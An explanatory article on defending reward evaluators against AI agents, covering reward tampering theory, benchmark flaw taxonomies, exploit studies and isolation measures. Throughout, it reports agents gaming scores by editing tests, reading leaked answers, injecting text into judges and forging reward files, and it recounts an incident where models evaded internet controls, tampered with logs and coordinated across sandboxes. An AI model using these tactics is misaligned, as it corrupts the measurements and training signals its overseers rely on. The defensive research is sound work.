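# Protecting reward evaluators from the agents they score

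## What a reward evaluator is and why the agent must be treated as untrusted

A reward evaluator is whatever turns an AI agent's work into a score. It can be a set of tests, a script that inspects a database, a second language model that reads what the agent did, or the service that runs these and returns a number. Developers use the scores to compare models and to train them. An agent can earn a high score for work it has not done if it can rewrite its evaluator, look up the answers, or give the evaluator instructions. Protecting an evaluator means preventing these kinds of cheating, or making them harder when they can't be prevented.

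The basic vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, calls the learner and decision maker the agent, and everything outside it the environment. At each step the agent receives a state and picks an action; one step later it receives a reward and a new state. The record of states, actions and rewards is called a trajectory. For an agent built on a language model, a state is usually some text or a screenshot, an action is a click, a typed line or a command, and the reward often arrives only once, at the end of the run.

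Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent because it defines the task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". They can stipulate this in a textbook, but someone who builds a training system has to make it true. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) points out that the usual algorithms assume a secure reward function and can perform badly when the agent is able to tamper with it.

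### Measuring a model and training it

When a score is used only to measure a model, a false pass makes the measurement wrong but doesn't change the model. In a November 2025 page on cheating in AI evaluations, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote that the result may not carry over outside the test, and that comparisons become unfair to models that follow the intent of the instructions. The problem is worst for agents that can run code or reach the internet, because both give them many unintended ways to finish a task.

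A false pass does more harm during training. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes whatever preceded a high reward more likely, and the reward is its only measure of whether the run succeeded. If one run in a thousand happens to find a way to alter the check, the update favours that run. The model may then carry the habit into later tests, a possibility NIST also raises.

### The kettle task

For example, an agent might have to order the cheapest kettle under £40 that arrives by Friday, using a copy of a shop's website. The shop lists one at £24 that arrives next Monday, one at £29 that arrives on Thursday and one at £35 that arrives on Wednesday, so the agent should order the £29 kettle. The reward evaluator scores the run using a database check, a language model and a recorded solution.

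| Part of the evaluator | What it is | In the kettle task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verifier | Code that scores by running tests or checking state | A script that queries the shop's database after the run and looks for exactly one order, for the £29 kettle |
| Judge | A language model that scores an answer or a run | A model that reads the trajectory and decides whether the agent compared prices and dates and reported its order truthfully |
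| Judge prompt | The judge's instructions and rubric, apart from the material it scores | The text that defines a proper comparison and a truthful report |
| Reference trace | A recorded correct solution or sequence of actions | A recording of a person who sorts kettles by price, checks delivery and orders the £29 one |
| Private rules | Criteria, thresholds and checks that the agent does not see | The weight of each scorer, and a rule that any extra item fails the run |
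| Scoring service | The separate process or server that receives a submission and returns a score | The server that combines the three results into a pass or a fail |

Each scorer can catch some of the errors that the others miss. A database query cannot show that the agent gave the buyer a false delivery date, and a judge may overlook a second order that the query would find immediately. The reference trace is the least precise of the three, because an agent can order the right kettle through a series of steps that nobody recorded.

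### Writing, reading and speaking

If this evaluator's scripts and database sit on the machine where the agent has a command line, the agent can edit the query, insert a row in the orders table without buying anything, or overwrite the file that holds the result. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews reported cases of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing the intended task, and sorts the flaws behind them into eight classes. This example falls into the class it calls isolation failure, where the agent and evaluator share an environment or even a process.

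The agent can also read the answer from files it has access to. Suppose a folder that the agent can open contains a reference trace with the name of the right kettle. The agent can then order that kettle without comparing anything, and the database check passes because the order is correct. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from a public benchmark, where the task was to identify telecom records that refer to the same entity. One agent found the hidden labels in a public repository, converted them into the required format and received full reward. In another run of the same task, the agent built a matching pipeline from the visible data and received the same reward.

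The agent can also address the judge, because the judge reads the trajectory, which contains everything the agent typed, from search terms to the closing message. If the agent writes a sentence in that message to the judge instead of the buyer, it goes into the judge's input. Text on a web page can also reach the judge through indirect prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in content that a model reads as data. An operator can remove the agent's write access and hide the reference trace without affecting the scoring, but the judge must read the trajectory to score it, so this channel has to stay open in some form.

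### Trust boundaries and the untrusted agent

Computer security classes these failures as breaches of secrecy, which means that only authorised parties can read something, or of integrity, which means that only authorised parties can change it. Zheng and colleagues make these separate conditions in their formal model, which requires that protected state stay hidden from the agent and that the agent not control state belonging to the scoring step.

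An evaluator needs integrity, and any part of it that would let the agent skip the work also needs secrecy. Sutton and Barto's textbook describes the line between agent and environment as a limit on the agent's control, not its knowledge; a person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it. On that account, integrity alone would be enough. That is true for the kettle rule, "cheapest, under £40, by Friday", which the agent has to know anyway, but the answer must also be secret because an agent that knew it could submit it without doing the work.

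A trust boundary separates the agent's side of a task from the evaluator's, and the evaluator must treat all data from the agent's side as hostile. In the kettle task, the agent's side includes its browser session, its files, its messages and any code it writes, while every row of the table above belongs to the evaluator's side. The handoff is the declared point at which work crosses the boundary for scoring. The orders table is hard to place on either side because the agent changes it legitimately by buying things and the verifier then reads it. To be safe, the agent should be able to affect that table only through the shop's checkout.

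This is an instance of least privilege, the rule that each component gets only the access its job requires. The agent needs a browser that can reach the shop, but not administrator rights or access to the open internet. Wang and colleagues list excessive permissions as a separate class of flaw, but note that such a flaw may be harmless alone and become serious in combination with others.

Calling the agent "hostile" is a design assumption, not a claim about its motives. Zheng and colleagues' threat model treats the evaluated agent and any untrusted code it invokes as the adversary, which may issue arbitrary commands, edit files, adapt to feedback and exploit mistakes in the task's own code. They trust the host machine, the operating system and the container software, but they trust the scoring procedure only inside its boundary and on validated inputs. There is some evidence for the assumption,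 as NIST cites reports of models that modified tests or scoring code during evaluations. It would be sensible even without that evidence, because an agent that deletes a results file while tidying up does the same damage as one that deletes it deliberately. According to NIST, the validity of a measurement depends on whether the run violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model intended.

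### Tampering and misspecification

An agent can get an undeserved score without breaching the evaluator. Suppose the programmer of the database check forgot "cheapest", so the check tests only that the kettle costs under £40 and arrives by Friday. An agent that orders the £35 kettle passes without altering anything, because the check is wrong. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) calls this reward gaming, the exploitation of a misspecified reward process. It reserves reward tampering for cases where the agent modifies the process by changing the reward function, the human feedback that trains it, or its input.

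The distinction matters because each problem needs a different repair. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) similarly separates flawed reward signals, which generally call for a change in what earns reward, from environments with too few constraints, which generally call for bug fixes and enforced limits. A stronger boundary won't fix a check that ignores price, but even a perfect check needs a boundary to keep the agent from editing it.

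*AI Finds A Way* concedes that the categories blur at the edges. For example, when the agent inserted a row in the orders table, one could say that it tampered with the verifier's input, or that the verifier was badly specified because it accepted an order with no matching payment. Everitt and Hutter allow both readings for faked inputs in general. Reading the reference trace is reward hacking even though the agent modifies nothing. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* classifies judge manipulation, such as speaking to the judge, as an exploit of the evaluator, and test rewriting as an exploit of the environment. For a defender, the useful question is probably which repair would have stopped the run.

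### Protecting the reward function or removing the incentive

The two classic answers to tampering are to put the reward function where the agent cannot touch it, and to change the agent's objective so that it gains nothing by tampering. Everitt and Hutter argued for the second. They define an agent as having an incentive for a change if the change contributes to optimising its objective. An incentive in this sense is a property of the objective, so designers can remove it by changing the objective.

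Their running example is a grid on which an agent moves rocks and diamonds to a goal area. The reward is Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the area). The designer sets Θ_diamond to +1 and Θ_rock to −1, but both settings are tiles on the grid, and the agent flips one by stepping on it. With one diamond and three rocks, the agent can earn at most 1 without flipping a tile, but it can earn 4 by flipping the rock tile and delivering everything.

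A standard agent compares plans by the reward it will receive, Σ R(Sₖ; Θₖ), which scores each future state Sₖ by the settings Θₖ in force when it arrives. Current-reward-function optimization instead scores the same states by the settings in force now, Σ R(Sₖ; Θₜ). The plan that flips the tile is then worth 1 − 3 = −2, so the agent fetches the diamond. It could still flip the tile, but that does not improve any plan. Everitt and Hutter trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite their own code. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, later published as a peer-reviewed journal article, reports an experiment on a similar grid. A standard agent quickly learned to tamper and collected more reward, while the modified agent left the reward alone and did much better at collecting diamonds.

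The method has a drawback that depends on whether the agent's planning accounts for how a changed reward function would change its later actions. If it does, the agent has an incentive to protect its current reward function from accidents, but also from its owner's corrections. If not, the owner can correct the function, but the agent will also walk across the reward tiles whenever they lie on the shortest path.

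Everitt and colleagues argue briefly against relying on protection. Isolation or encryption may work for a time, they write, but "a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defenses". This is a conjecture, and they offer no measurement for it. Their post judged such hacking to be beyond the agents of the day in most environments, but that has changed. An appendix to *Incident-Arena*, a benchmark of October 2026, records an agent that ran its own code on the machine that graded it, through a flaw in an earlier version of a task. NIST also cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who built impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that more capable models generally cheated more. Both findings fit the conjecture, but they do not show that a well-built boundary must fail, since the *Incident-Arena* agent used a flaw that had been left in the task.

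Even so, developers rely on protecting the evaluator. Anyone testing a finished model has no choice, because the objective that shaped it is already fixed. During training, current-reward-function optimization is hard to use because the agent needs both a model of the world, to simulate plans, and query access to the reward function. Query access means that it can obtain the reward of any state without visiting it. An agent that plans but learns to predict reward from the rewards it has observed will, after a few accidental flips of a tile, predict that flipping increases reward. Language-model agents mostly use model-free learning from the scores of completed runs, and Everitt and colleagues expected model-free algorithms to be harder to convert to current-reward-function optimization. Their own experiment used a model-free version, but it trained separate value functions for rocks and diamonds,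 which is feasible when a task has two possible reward functions.

Query access also conflicts with secrecy. On the grid, it reveals a rule. In the kettle task, the agent could check each kettle to see whether ordering it would pass. With a judge, the agent could try different closing messages until one scored well.

Later proposals that change the agent's incentives have not yet replaced protection either. Uesato and colleagues combine human approval with a procedure that decouples the feedback from the action the agent takes. They prove that this gives the agent the right incentives for one class of corruption, and report that the method scales to complex 3D environments. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) removes the incentive during training in a small finite model, but leaves open whether a large model forms the internal description that the method needs.

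The two answers are less opposed than they look. If the scoring service always grades the kettle run with a clean copy of the query, an agent that edited the working copy gains no reward from the edit, so training doesn't reinforce it. Conversely, Everitt and Hutter note that an agent built to optimise the original reward function has to rely on some memory of that function, which the agent might also change.

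## The paths from an agent to its own score

An agent's work passes through several steps before it becomes a score, and the agent may be able to influence the result at each step. Zheng and colleagues divide a run into six phases: setup, the agent phase, handoff, scoring, reward collection and release. They also set out seven conditions a run must meet, which they call integrity dimensions.

| Dimension | What must hold |
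| --- | --- |
| I1, observation integrity | The agent cannot see protected material, such as answers or private rules |
| I2, authority integrity | The agent cannot control anything that belongs to the scoring step |
| I3, handoff integrity | Only the declared outputs of the agent reach the scoring step |
| I4, reward provenance | The reported score comes from the trusted scoring step |
| I5, failure handling | A crash, a timeout, a skipped check or malformed output never counts as a pass |
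| I6, release and reset integrity | Logs, feedback and leftovers from one run neither reveal protected material nor affect another run |
| I7, semantic adequacy | A pass means that the agent did the intended task |

An operator can check I1 to I6 from the infrastructure's records, because they depend on who read or changed what, but checking I7 requires judgment. In the telecom task, the agent submitted clusters copied from leaked labels. Its file had the right name, format and content, and arrived through the permitted channel. Only someone who knew where the labels came from could tell that the agent had skipped the work.

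Zheng and colleagues wrote I1 to I6 as a formal model in TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave, and ran a program that explores every state the model can reach. They confirmed that safe configurations never reach a bad state, that unsafe ones do, and that an honest run can still finish. They needed the last check because a system that blocked every run would be safe but useless. These results hold for the model, and a benchmark's operator still has to show that the real benchmark behaves like it.

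### One run, step by step

During setup, the operator prepares the copy of the shop, the browser and the database for the kettle task. If the reference trace is in a folder the agent can open, the environment already violates I1. If the operator forgets to clear the database, an order for the £29 kettle may remain from an earlier run, and the verifier will find it even if the new agent buys nothing (I6).

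In the agent phase, the agent browses, types and perhaps runs commands, and it can now read the exposed trace or edit the verifier's query (I2). The vulnerability usually exists before the agent starts. In the exploits that Zheng and colleagues reviewed, the most common enabling condition they could classify was trusted state that the agent had permission to write to.

At the handoff, the infrastructure carries the declared outputs across the trust boundary. In the kettle task, these are the orders table and the trajectory. Copying the agent's whole working folder would be simpler, but the copy might include an altered script that the scorer then runs (I3).

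Even a declared output can contain settings that change how it is checked. In one of Zheng and colleagues' cases, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program called the kernel checks each proof. The agent submitted an invalid proof in a source file that also turned off the kernel's check. The verifier ran in isolation and rebuilt the project from scratch, but it still gave full reward because it used the settings in the submitted file.

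Scoring can go wrong even if the agent never touches the scorer. If the judge's reply breaks off before it gives a verdict, the scoring service has to record a failure (I5). Otherwise, an agent could pass by making the judge crash. A check can also run correctly but test the wrong thing (I7). *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asked for a script to monitor disk health. One agent's script passed even though it ignored the diagnostic data and based its reports on names such as "healthy_ssd" and "failing_hdd".

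Next, the service collects the result. If it reads the score from a file that the agent could have written, the agent can set its own score, however good the tests are (I4).

Releasing logs or scores can pass information back to an agent. A log entry such as "failed: extra item in order" reveals a private rule to anyone who reads it before the next run. A service that returns an exact score after every submission lets an agent work out the rules by trial and error (I6).

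### Eight kinds of flaw

Wang and colleagues base their eight classes on defects in the benchmark's design. They use the classes to guide BenchJack, an auditing tool in which a coding agent reads a benchmark's source, lists its flaws and builds a working exploit. The table gives one example of each class. SWE-bench Verified and FrontierSWE test programming, MLE-bench tests machine-learning engineering, WebArena tests web navigation, NetArena tests network management, and AgentBench covers a mix of tasks. The last column follows the mapping by Zheng and colleagues.

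| Flaw class | Example | Dimensions it can violate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V1, isolation failure | SWE-bench Verified runs the agent's patch and the tests in one container, and its clean-up leaves new files in place | I1, I2, I3, I4 or I6, depending on what the agent can reach |
| V2, answers shipped with the test | One NetArena application has a public repository with 5,000 questions and their answers | I1, sometimes I7 |
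| V3, remote code execution | AgentBench's database scorer runs some submitted answers as code | I3 leading to I2, sometimes I4 |
| V4, prompt injection of the judge | WebArena inserts the agent's answer into the judge's input without marking where it starts and ends | I3 and I7, sometimes I2 |
| V5, weak string matching | Many WebArena tasks accept any answer that contains the expected word or number, so one long list passes many of them | I7, sometimes I5 |
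| V6, gaps in the evaluation logic | When a metric crashes, MLE-bench records an empty score that later steps do not treat as a failure | I5 and I7, sometimes I3 or I4 |
| V7, trusting untrusted output | FrontierSWE reads the reward from a file in a folder that the agent can write to | I3 leading to I4, or I2; sometimes I5 |
| V8, excessive permissions | An AgentBench container has administrator rights and access to the host's container software, though its task needs neither | I1, I2, I6 or I7, or none |

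The two schemes don't match one-to-one because they describe different things. A shared container is a flaw in V1, but it violates a dimension only if it gives the agent a path to something protected. Zheng and colleagues made this mapping to compare BenchJack with their own tool, so they have an interest in the result, but they fixed the rules for translating findings before scoring either tool.

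### How weaknesses combine

A single weakness often isn't enough to change a score. Suppose the kettle agent can write to the folder where the scorer leaves its result. This violates I2, but the agent gains nothing if the scorer overwrites the file at the end of every run. But if the scorer crashes before overwriting the file, and the service accepts whatever file it finds, the agent's file becomes the score.

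In FrontierSWE, the agent and the verifier ran one after the other in the same sandbox, so the agent could write a winning result before scoring began. If the scoring script stopped early, the benchmark collected that result. In AgentBench, the scorer ran an agent's answer as code, and the container's extra permissions could let that code take control of the host machine.

Zheng and colleagues found 110 of these chains in the runs they reviewed, in which an exploit began with one weakness and took effect through another. In 106 of them, the two weaknesses belonged to different classes. The most common sequence, with 24 cases, ran from control of trusted state to a reward from an untrusted source (I2 to I4). Another 21 went from control of trusted state to a failure that counted as a pass (I2 to I5), and 13 went from an undeclared handoff to such a failure (I3 to I5). Forged rewards and mishandled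 failures came at the end of a chain 77 times and at the start only 5 times.

A defender can therefore stop some attacks without finding their starting point. If the service in the kettle example treats every crash as a failed run, the agent's file does no harm even though the folder is still writable. But another path may lead from the same folder to the score. A structural fix such as a separate scoring environment is also incomplete, since it removes most exposure on I1 to I4 but none on I5 or I7.

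### Cheating that nobody requested

An agent that has a path to its own score may not take it. Researchers can measure agents' tendency to cheat under one set of conditions by giving them an ordinary task and counting how often they cheat. They can also ask agents to cheat and count the tasks on which they succeed, which measures the openings that a determined attacker can find.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) ran ordinary agents and scripted attacks on the same three tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying small images and classifying the sentiment of text. Each agent worked in a folder that held the training script, the evaluation script and the data. It proposed edits, and the system applied them and ran the scripts. The models were TinyLlama (about 1 billion parameters) and Qwen (about 7 billion), both small open chat models.

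For the ordinary runs, Atinafu and Cohen built two agents on each model and asked them only to improve the metric. They ran 40 episodes per task, for a total of 240 per model under each of four sets of protections. The agents tried to tamper with the evaluation in half of the episodes. The researchers recorded no attempts to read test data during training. When agents could edit the evaluation script, many reported scores were well above those from a clean copy of the scorer.

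The tampering figure is easy to overinterpret. Atinafu and Cohen counted any edit to the evaluation script as an attempt, whether clumsy or deliberate. They also pooled the two agents, so the rate of exactly 0.5 could mean that one agent edited the script every time and the other never did. Their log could miss files opened through a separate process, which makes the zero for test data less certain too. They warn against extending the results to all language-model agents, and I would not extrapolate to current frontier agents, which are far stronger than either model tested.

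Under the same conditions, the scripted attacks altered the evaluation and read the test data in every episode when there was no protection. Locking the evaluation script stopped only the tampering, and blocking access to the test data stopped only the reading. Using both protections stopped both attacks, which supports treating observation (I1) and authority (I2) as separate problems.

Stronger models have also looked for answers without being told to. NIST cites the testing company Scale AI, which caught models using search tools to find the answers to benchmark questions. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developers claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fixes from the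 project's version history.

### Cheating on request

Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks. It reported 219 distinct flaws and produced exploits that achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, where the exploit passed every task in the database part but not the rest.

Each of these exploits had to go through the benchmark's official entry point, use a default or minimal agent, and rely only on information and actions available to a model during the evaluation. But the auditing agent could study the benchmark's source code while designing the exploit, which a model under test may not be able to do. One exploit chain on WebArena also used a stand-in model that answered the judge's calls as well as the agent's, which a model under test normally couldn't do. The near-perfect scores show how weak the benchmarks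 were, but they don't measure how often models exploit them.

Most of the 219 flaws affected either one task or a whole benchmark. The high scores came mainly from a few benchmark-wide flaws, especially isolation failure (V1) and trust in untrusted output (V7). Wang and colleagues rated prompt injection of the judge (V4) among the milder classes.

Zeng and colleagues tested individual tasks, using attackers that could not see the verifier's source. They gave three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks of command-line work, and told them to pass the verifier without solving the task. The models passed in 4,848 runs, and a judge classed about three quarters of those runs as cheating. Of the 1,860 tasks, 409 (22%) could be exploited. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, 47 of 89 tasks could be exploited.

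Zeng and colleagues checked by hand the first 49 environments with a reported cheat and found no false positives. This supports the cases they counted, but the true number of exploitable tasks could be higher, since three models may have missed some ways to cheat. Related papers also give different task counts. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports the same number of cheating runs, 3,632, but 331 environments, and *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) reports 323. The three counts range from 17% to 22% of the 1,860 tasks.

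A task's verifier often had several flaws that let agents pass without doing the work. One task asked the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed it with empty software packages that had the right names, with a dummy process that looked like the display server, and with a fake command that printed the three resolutions. Repairing one flaw would leave the others, so Zeng and colleagues attack a verifier again after each repair.

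### A selected collection of runs

Zheng and colleagues' corpus mixes spontaneous and requested cheating. They drew 456 trajectories from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks, and three annotators reviewed each one. They found reward hacking in 314, or 69%, and 80 of these contained more than one independent exploit.

The 69% that Zheng and colleagues cite as confirmation of the scale of the problem is not a base rate, because they selected the trajectories, required complete records for each, and included elicited exploits. If none of the remaining runs contained reward hacking, the share in the full set would be about 1%. The true share could be much higher, but we can't estimate it from this corpus.

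The label also covers attempts that did not affect the score. In one run, the agent lacked permission to write to the folder for graded results, so it got a sandbox control service to write the file instead. The verifier later rejected the file and the reward was zero, but the annotators still recorded an exploit. The weakness was in the sandbox, not in the task's files, so other benchmarks on the same sandbox could have inherited it without their developers knowing.

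The corpus is more useful for showing how exploits develop. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%. Agents typically did legitimate work before they tried to cheat. Inspecting only an agent's first steps would therefore miss most attempts, and checking the final answer cannot show how the agent reached it. Reviewing the task files before a run can find many of the possible exploits, but only records made during the run can show whether an agent used one.

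### The Hugging Face incident

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026 got around the controls that kept them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. The main actor was an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol, and the models were running under reduced safeguards. OpenAI describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, so the incident belongs with the spontaneous cases, although the tasks concerned cybersecurity.

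Early reports described an attempt to steal answers to ExploitGym, the benchmark the models were working on. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the models had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for them. The August investigation reached a different conclusion. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI to prepare METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, says the agents' apparent motive was to understand how the ExploitGym scorer worked.

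According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), the agents developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting cheats, and tried to tamper with logs along the way. Hiding the answers would not have removed their motive to trick the scorer, because they already had a way to cheat and needed the scorer to accept it. An operator of such agents has to protect the scorer's code and records as well as the answers, and should probably assume that the agents will learn how the scorer works.

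A scorer that withstands one agent may not withstand hundreds that share what they learn. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board, and according to noze, 700 took part in the attack. Of the seven dimensions, I6 comes closest to this problem, since it covers information that passes between runs. METR also found, according to noze, that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, which is a serious problem for any judge that scores a run from its transcript.

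OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also redacted the report, though METR states that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, the agents had weaker supervision in the evaluation than they would have had in a product.

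## Moving the grader out of the agent's environment

An agent that shares a machine with its evaluator can edit the tests, leave programs running or write the result file. Operators can prevent most of this tampering by grading in an environment the agent has never entered, called a separate verifier. How well this works depends on what the operator transfers from the agent's environment and what the verifier does with it.

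### From the agent's last action to the score

The environments are usually containers, which are isolated sets of files and processes on a shared host machine. In the kettle task, one container could hold the agent and its browser, and another could hold the shop and its database. The operator creates a third container for the verifier only after the agent has finished.

When the agent's turn ends, the infrastructure stops the agent and every process it started. Most verifiers then run code that the agent wrote, which can start new processes, so the infrastructure has to stop the agent's processes again. While developing the benchmark of long programming tasks presented in *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) attacked its verifiers. One of their submissions started a background process that overwrote the reward file with a 1, and the verifier passed it. The verifiers now end the agent's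 processes before they compute the reward.

The next step is to copy only the declared outputs. In Harbor, a framework for running agents in containers, the task's configuration file lists the paths to copy, which may point to a single answer file. According to Prime Intellect's documentation, its software for running Harbor tasks collects the listed files from the agent's container, stops that container, and then collects evidence from the containers that run supporting services. This suits the kettle task because the orders table can come straight from the shop's container, and the agent never handles the file that the verifier reads.

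A careless list of outputs weakens the boundary. In their work on hardening verifiers for command-line tasks, Zeng and colleagues build a first version of the list automatically by running the reference solution in a disposable environment and recording which files it changes. They warn that too broad a list can carry over altered inputs or programs that the verifier will later run. A list based on one solution may also be too narrow, since another honest solution might save its work elsewhere.

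The verifier then starts from a clean image, which is a stored copy of a container's files that the agent has never touched. The operator adds the tests there, so they are never in the agent's container. For programming tasks, the verifier should also rebuild the program from source. Zeng, Liu and Lin copy the agent's workspace into the verifier because the work is a whole codebase, but they don't use any compiled programs in it.

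Submitted code should run as an unprivileged user, an account with few rights. In *Multi-step SWE*, this user can neither write the reward file nor read the expected outputs. Zheng and colleagues describe a case that shows why such limits matter inside a clean container. An agent had to write a program that generates walking, jumping and running movements for a simulated robot. The submitted program also rewrote the verifier's model of the robot, reducing its masses almost to zero so that nearly any movement would pass. The model was unchanged until the verifier ran the program. Running the program from an account without write access to the model would have prevented the change.

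Finally, the scoring service reads the score from the grader's own output, through a channel that the agent's code cannot write to. The verifier must also make sure it is running its own grader. In another attack by Zeng, Liu and Lin, the submission included a class with the same name as part of the standard Java test software, and its version reported every test as passing. Zeng, Liu and Lin fixed this by putting the scorer's test runner first in Java's search order.

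Separation has a practical drawback, because Harbor's separate verifier can inspect copied files but not running processes. If the task is to set up a working server, the agent has to save everything needed to restart it. But separation also lets operators regrade old runs. Terminal-Bench 3.0, which also separates the two containers, logs the copied files so that its maintainers can rescore a run after correcting a verifier.

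### Crashes, timeouts and missing tests

A grader fails closed if a run passes only when every required check has finished and succeeded. The simplest way to build such a grader is to start the score at zero and change it only at the end. If the kettle verifier crashes before querying the database, the score stays at zero.

An agent may find it easier to break a test than to pass it, and a script that looks only for failed tests will find none if the tests never ran. The *Multi-step SWE* verifiers therefore give a reward of zero if the build fails, if a group of tests runs fewer cases than declared, or if grading exceeds its time limit. The second rule requires a stored count of the expected cases. Without it, a report of three passes and no failures would look perfect even if forty cases should have run.

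Failing closed also penalizes some honest runs. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster, as many as 6% of the tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The cluster was killing each container as soon as it exceeded its resource allotment. Such errors lower benchmark scores and also give the model false feedback in training. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training agents in many environments, points out that developers can retry or drop a lost session, but the model trains on a false zero from the environment as if it were a real outcome.

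It therefore helps to have a third result, "no valid score", which never counts as a pass and lets the operator rerun the attempt. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 60 software-engineering tasks, uses a broad version of this rule. It discards and reruns any attempt that reaches the five-hour limit or ends in an agent or infrastructure error, even if the grader has already scored it. If no rerun produces a valid grade, the benchmark leaves the attempt out of the pass rate.

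This rule can favour an agent whose bad runs tend to crash. Suppose an agent would pass 40% of its attempts, but half of its failing attempts end in an error. Out of ten attempts, four pass, three fail and three are dropped and rerun. The reruns follow the same pattern, so the reported pass rate tends towards 4/7, or 57%. This can happen without the agent intending it, but some agents do break their own sessions. *Avalon-M1* reports agents that killed the program controlling their sandbox or moved system libraries, ending the session each time. Agents probed the platform in 25 environments, and in one hacking exercise they did so in 23 of 146 sessions.

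An operator should probably allow reruns only when the infrastructure's own records show that a fault had a cause the agent couldn't affect, and count all other errors as failures. Retries also need a limit. *Avalon-M1* lists unlimited regrading among the failures of language-model graders, alongside timeouts and replies without a verdict.

### What each partial measure removes

Many operators use weaker measures instead of a separate verifier, or in addition to it. Zheng and colleagues estimated how much of their corpus, 419 exploit episodes in 178 task packages, would have been removed by a separate verifier and by each of five weaker measures. They asked whether each measure alone would have made an episode's route impossible. They counted a package as removed on a dimension only if the measure stopped every episode that used that dimension.

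| Measure, used alone | Exposed task packages removed |
| --- | --- |
| Separate verifier | 82–95% on I1 to I4 |
| Hiding the verifier's files until grading | Most of the separate verifier's effect on I1 |
| Running the agent as an unprivileged user | About half on I1 and I2 |
| Making task files read-only | About a third on I2 |
| Limiting system calls and special privileges | 2% |
| Blocking network access | 2% |

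The separate verifier was the only measure that removed any packages on I3 (handoff), I4 (reward provenance) or I6 (release and reset). No measure affected I5 (failure handling) or I7 (semantic adequacy), because both depend on how the verifier interprets a result. Even a perfectly isolated verifier can treat a crash as a pass or test the wrong thing.

Hiding files worked well because most leaks of protected material came from files present in the agent's environment. Moving them out takes little effort and works in both training and testing. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, describes cleaning the version history before training runs, removing files that could reveal a solution, or building a new environment with only the required materials.

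Making the task's scripts read-only protects them but not everything they rely on. An agent can alter a software package that the test script imports, or ask a running service to write to a file on its behalf. The work the agent submits can also interfere with grading, as the robot program did.

A separate user account hides a file from the agent only if the file's permissions exclude that account, and in Zheng and colleagues' formal model, the protection depends on this condition. This protection also fails if a program with more privileges carries out the agent's requests. The agent that used a sandbox control service to write into the folder for graded results was running as an unprivileged user, and its direct attempts to open the reference folder had failed. But the service accepted requests from inside the container without a password and wrote the file with full administrator rights.

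Limits on system calls restrict which requests a program can make to the operating system. They closed only two packages in the corpus, both involving escapes through the software that controls the container. These escapes are serious because an agent that takes over the control software may be able to undo the other measures. The small number of packages closed is therefore a weak reason to leave the limits out.

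Zheng and colleagues made these estimates from recorded runs, without rerunning any agents. An agent that finds one route closed may look for another, so the real reduction in cheating could be smaller. Some of the percentages also rest on few cases. For example, only 38 packages were exposed on I4. In the formal model, a separate verifier closes I1, I3 and I4 completely. The measured figures are lower because the model leaves out some routes, such as a protected answer in a mailbox the agent is supposed to read, or harmful content inside a permitted file.

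### Why 2% may understate network limits

The network figure depends heavily on which runs Zheng and colleagues collected, and most of the exploits in those runs were local. By contrast, the Terminal-Bench maintainers report in an update on leaderboard integrity that the most frequent loophole was agents finding solutions on the internet.

Instructions may also have lowered the count. Most of the corpus comes from Terminal-Bench 3, whose maintainers leave the internet open but tell agents not to look for task-specific solutions or hints. They call this "surprisingly effective". If they are right, agents often didn't use an open route to the answers, and closing that route would show no benefit in those runs. But an instruction protects the score only while agents follow it, and training that rewards passing gives them an incentive to stop.

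The counting rule works in the same direction. If one agent downloaded a task's answers and another found them in a local folder, a network block would stop only the first, and the package would still count as exposed.

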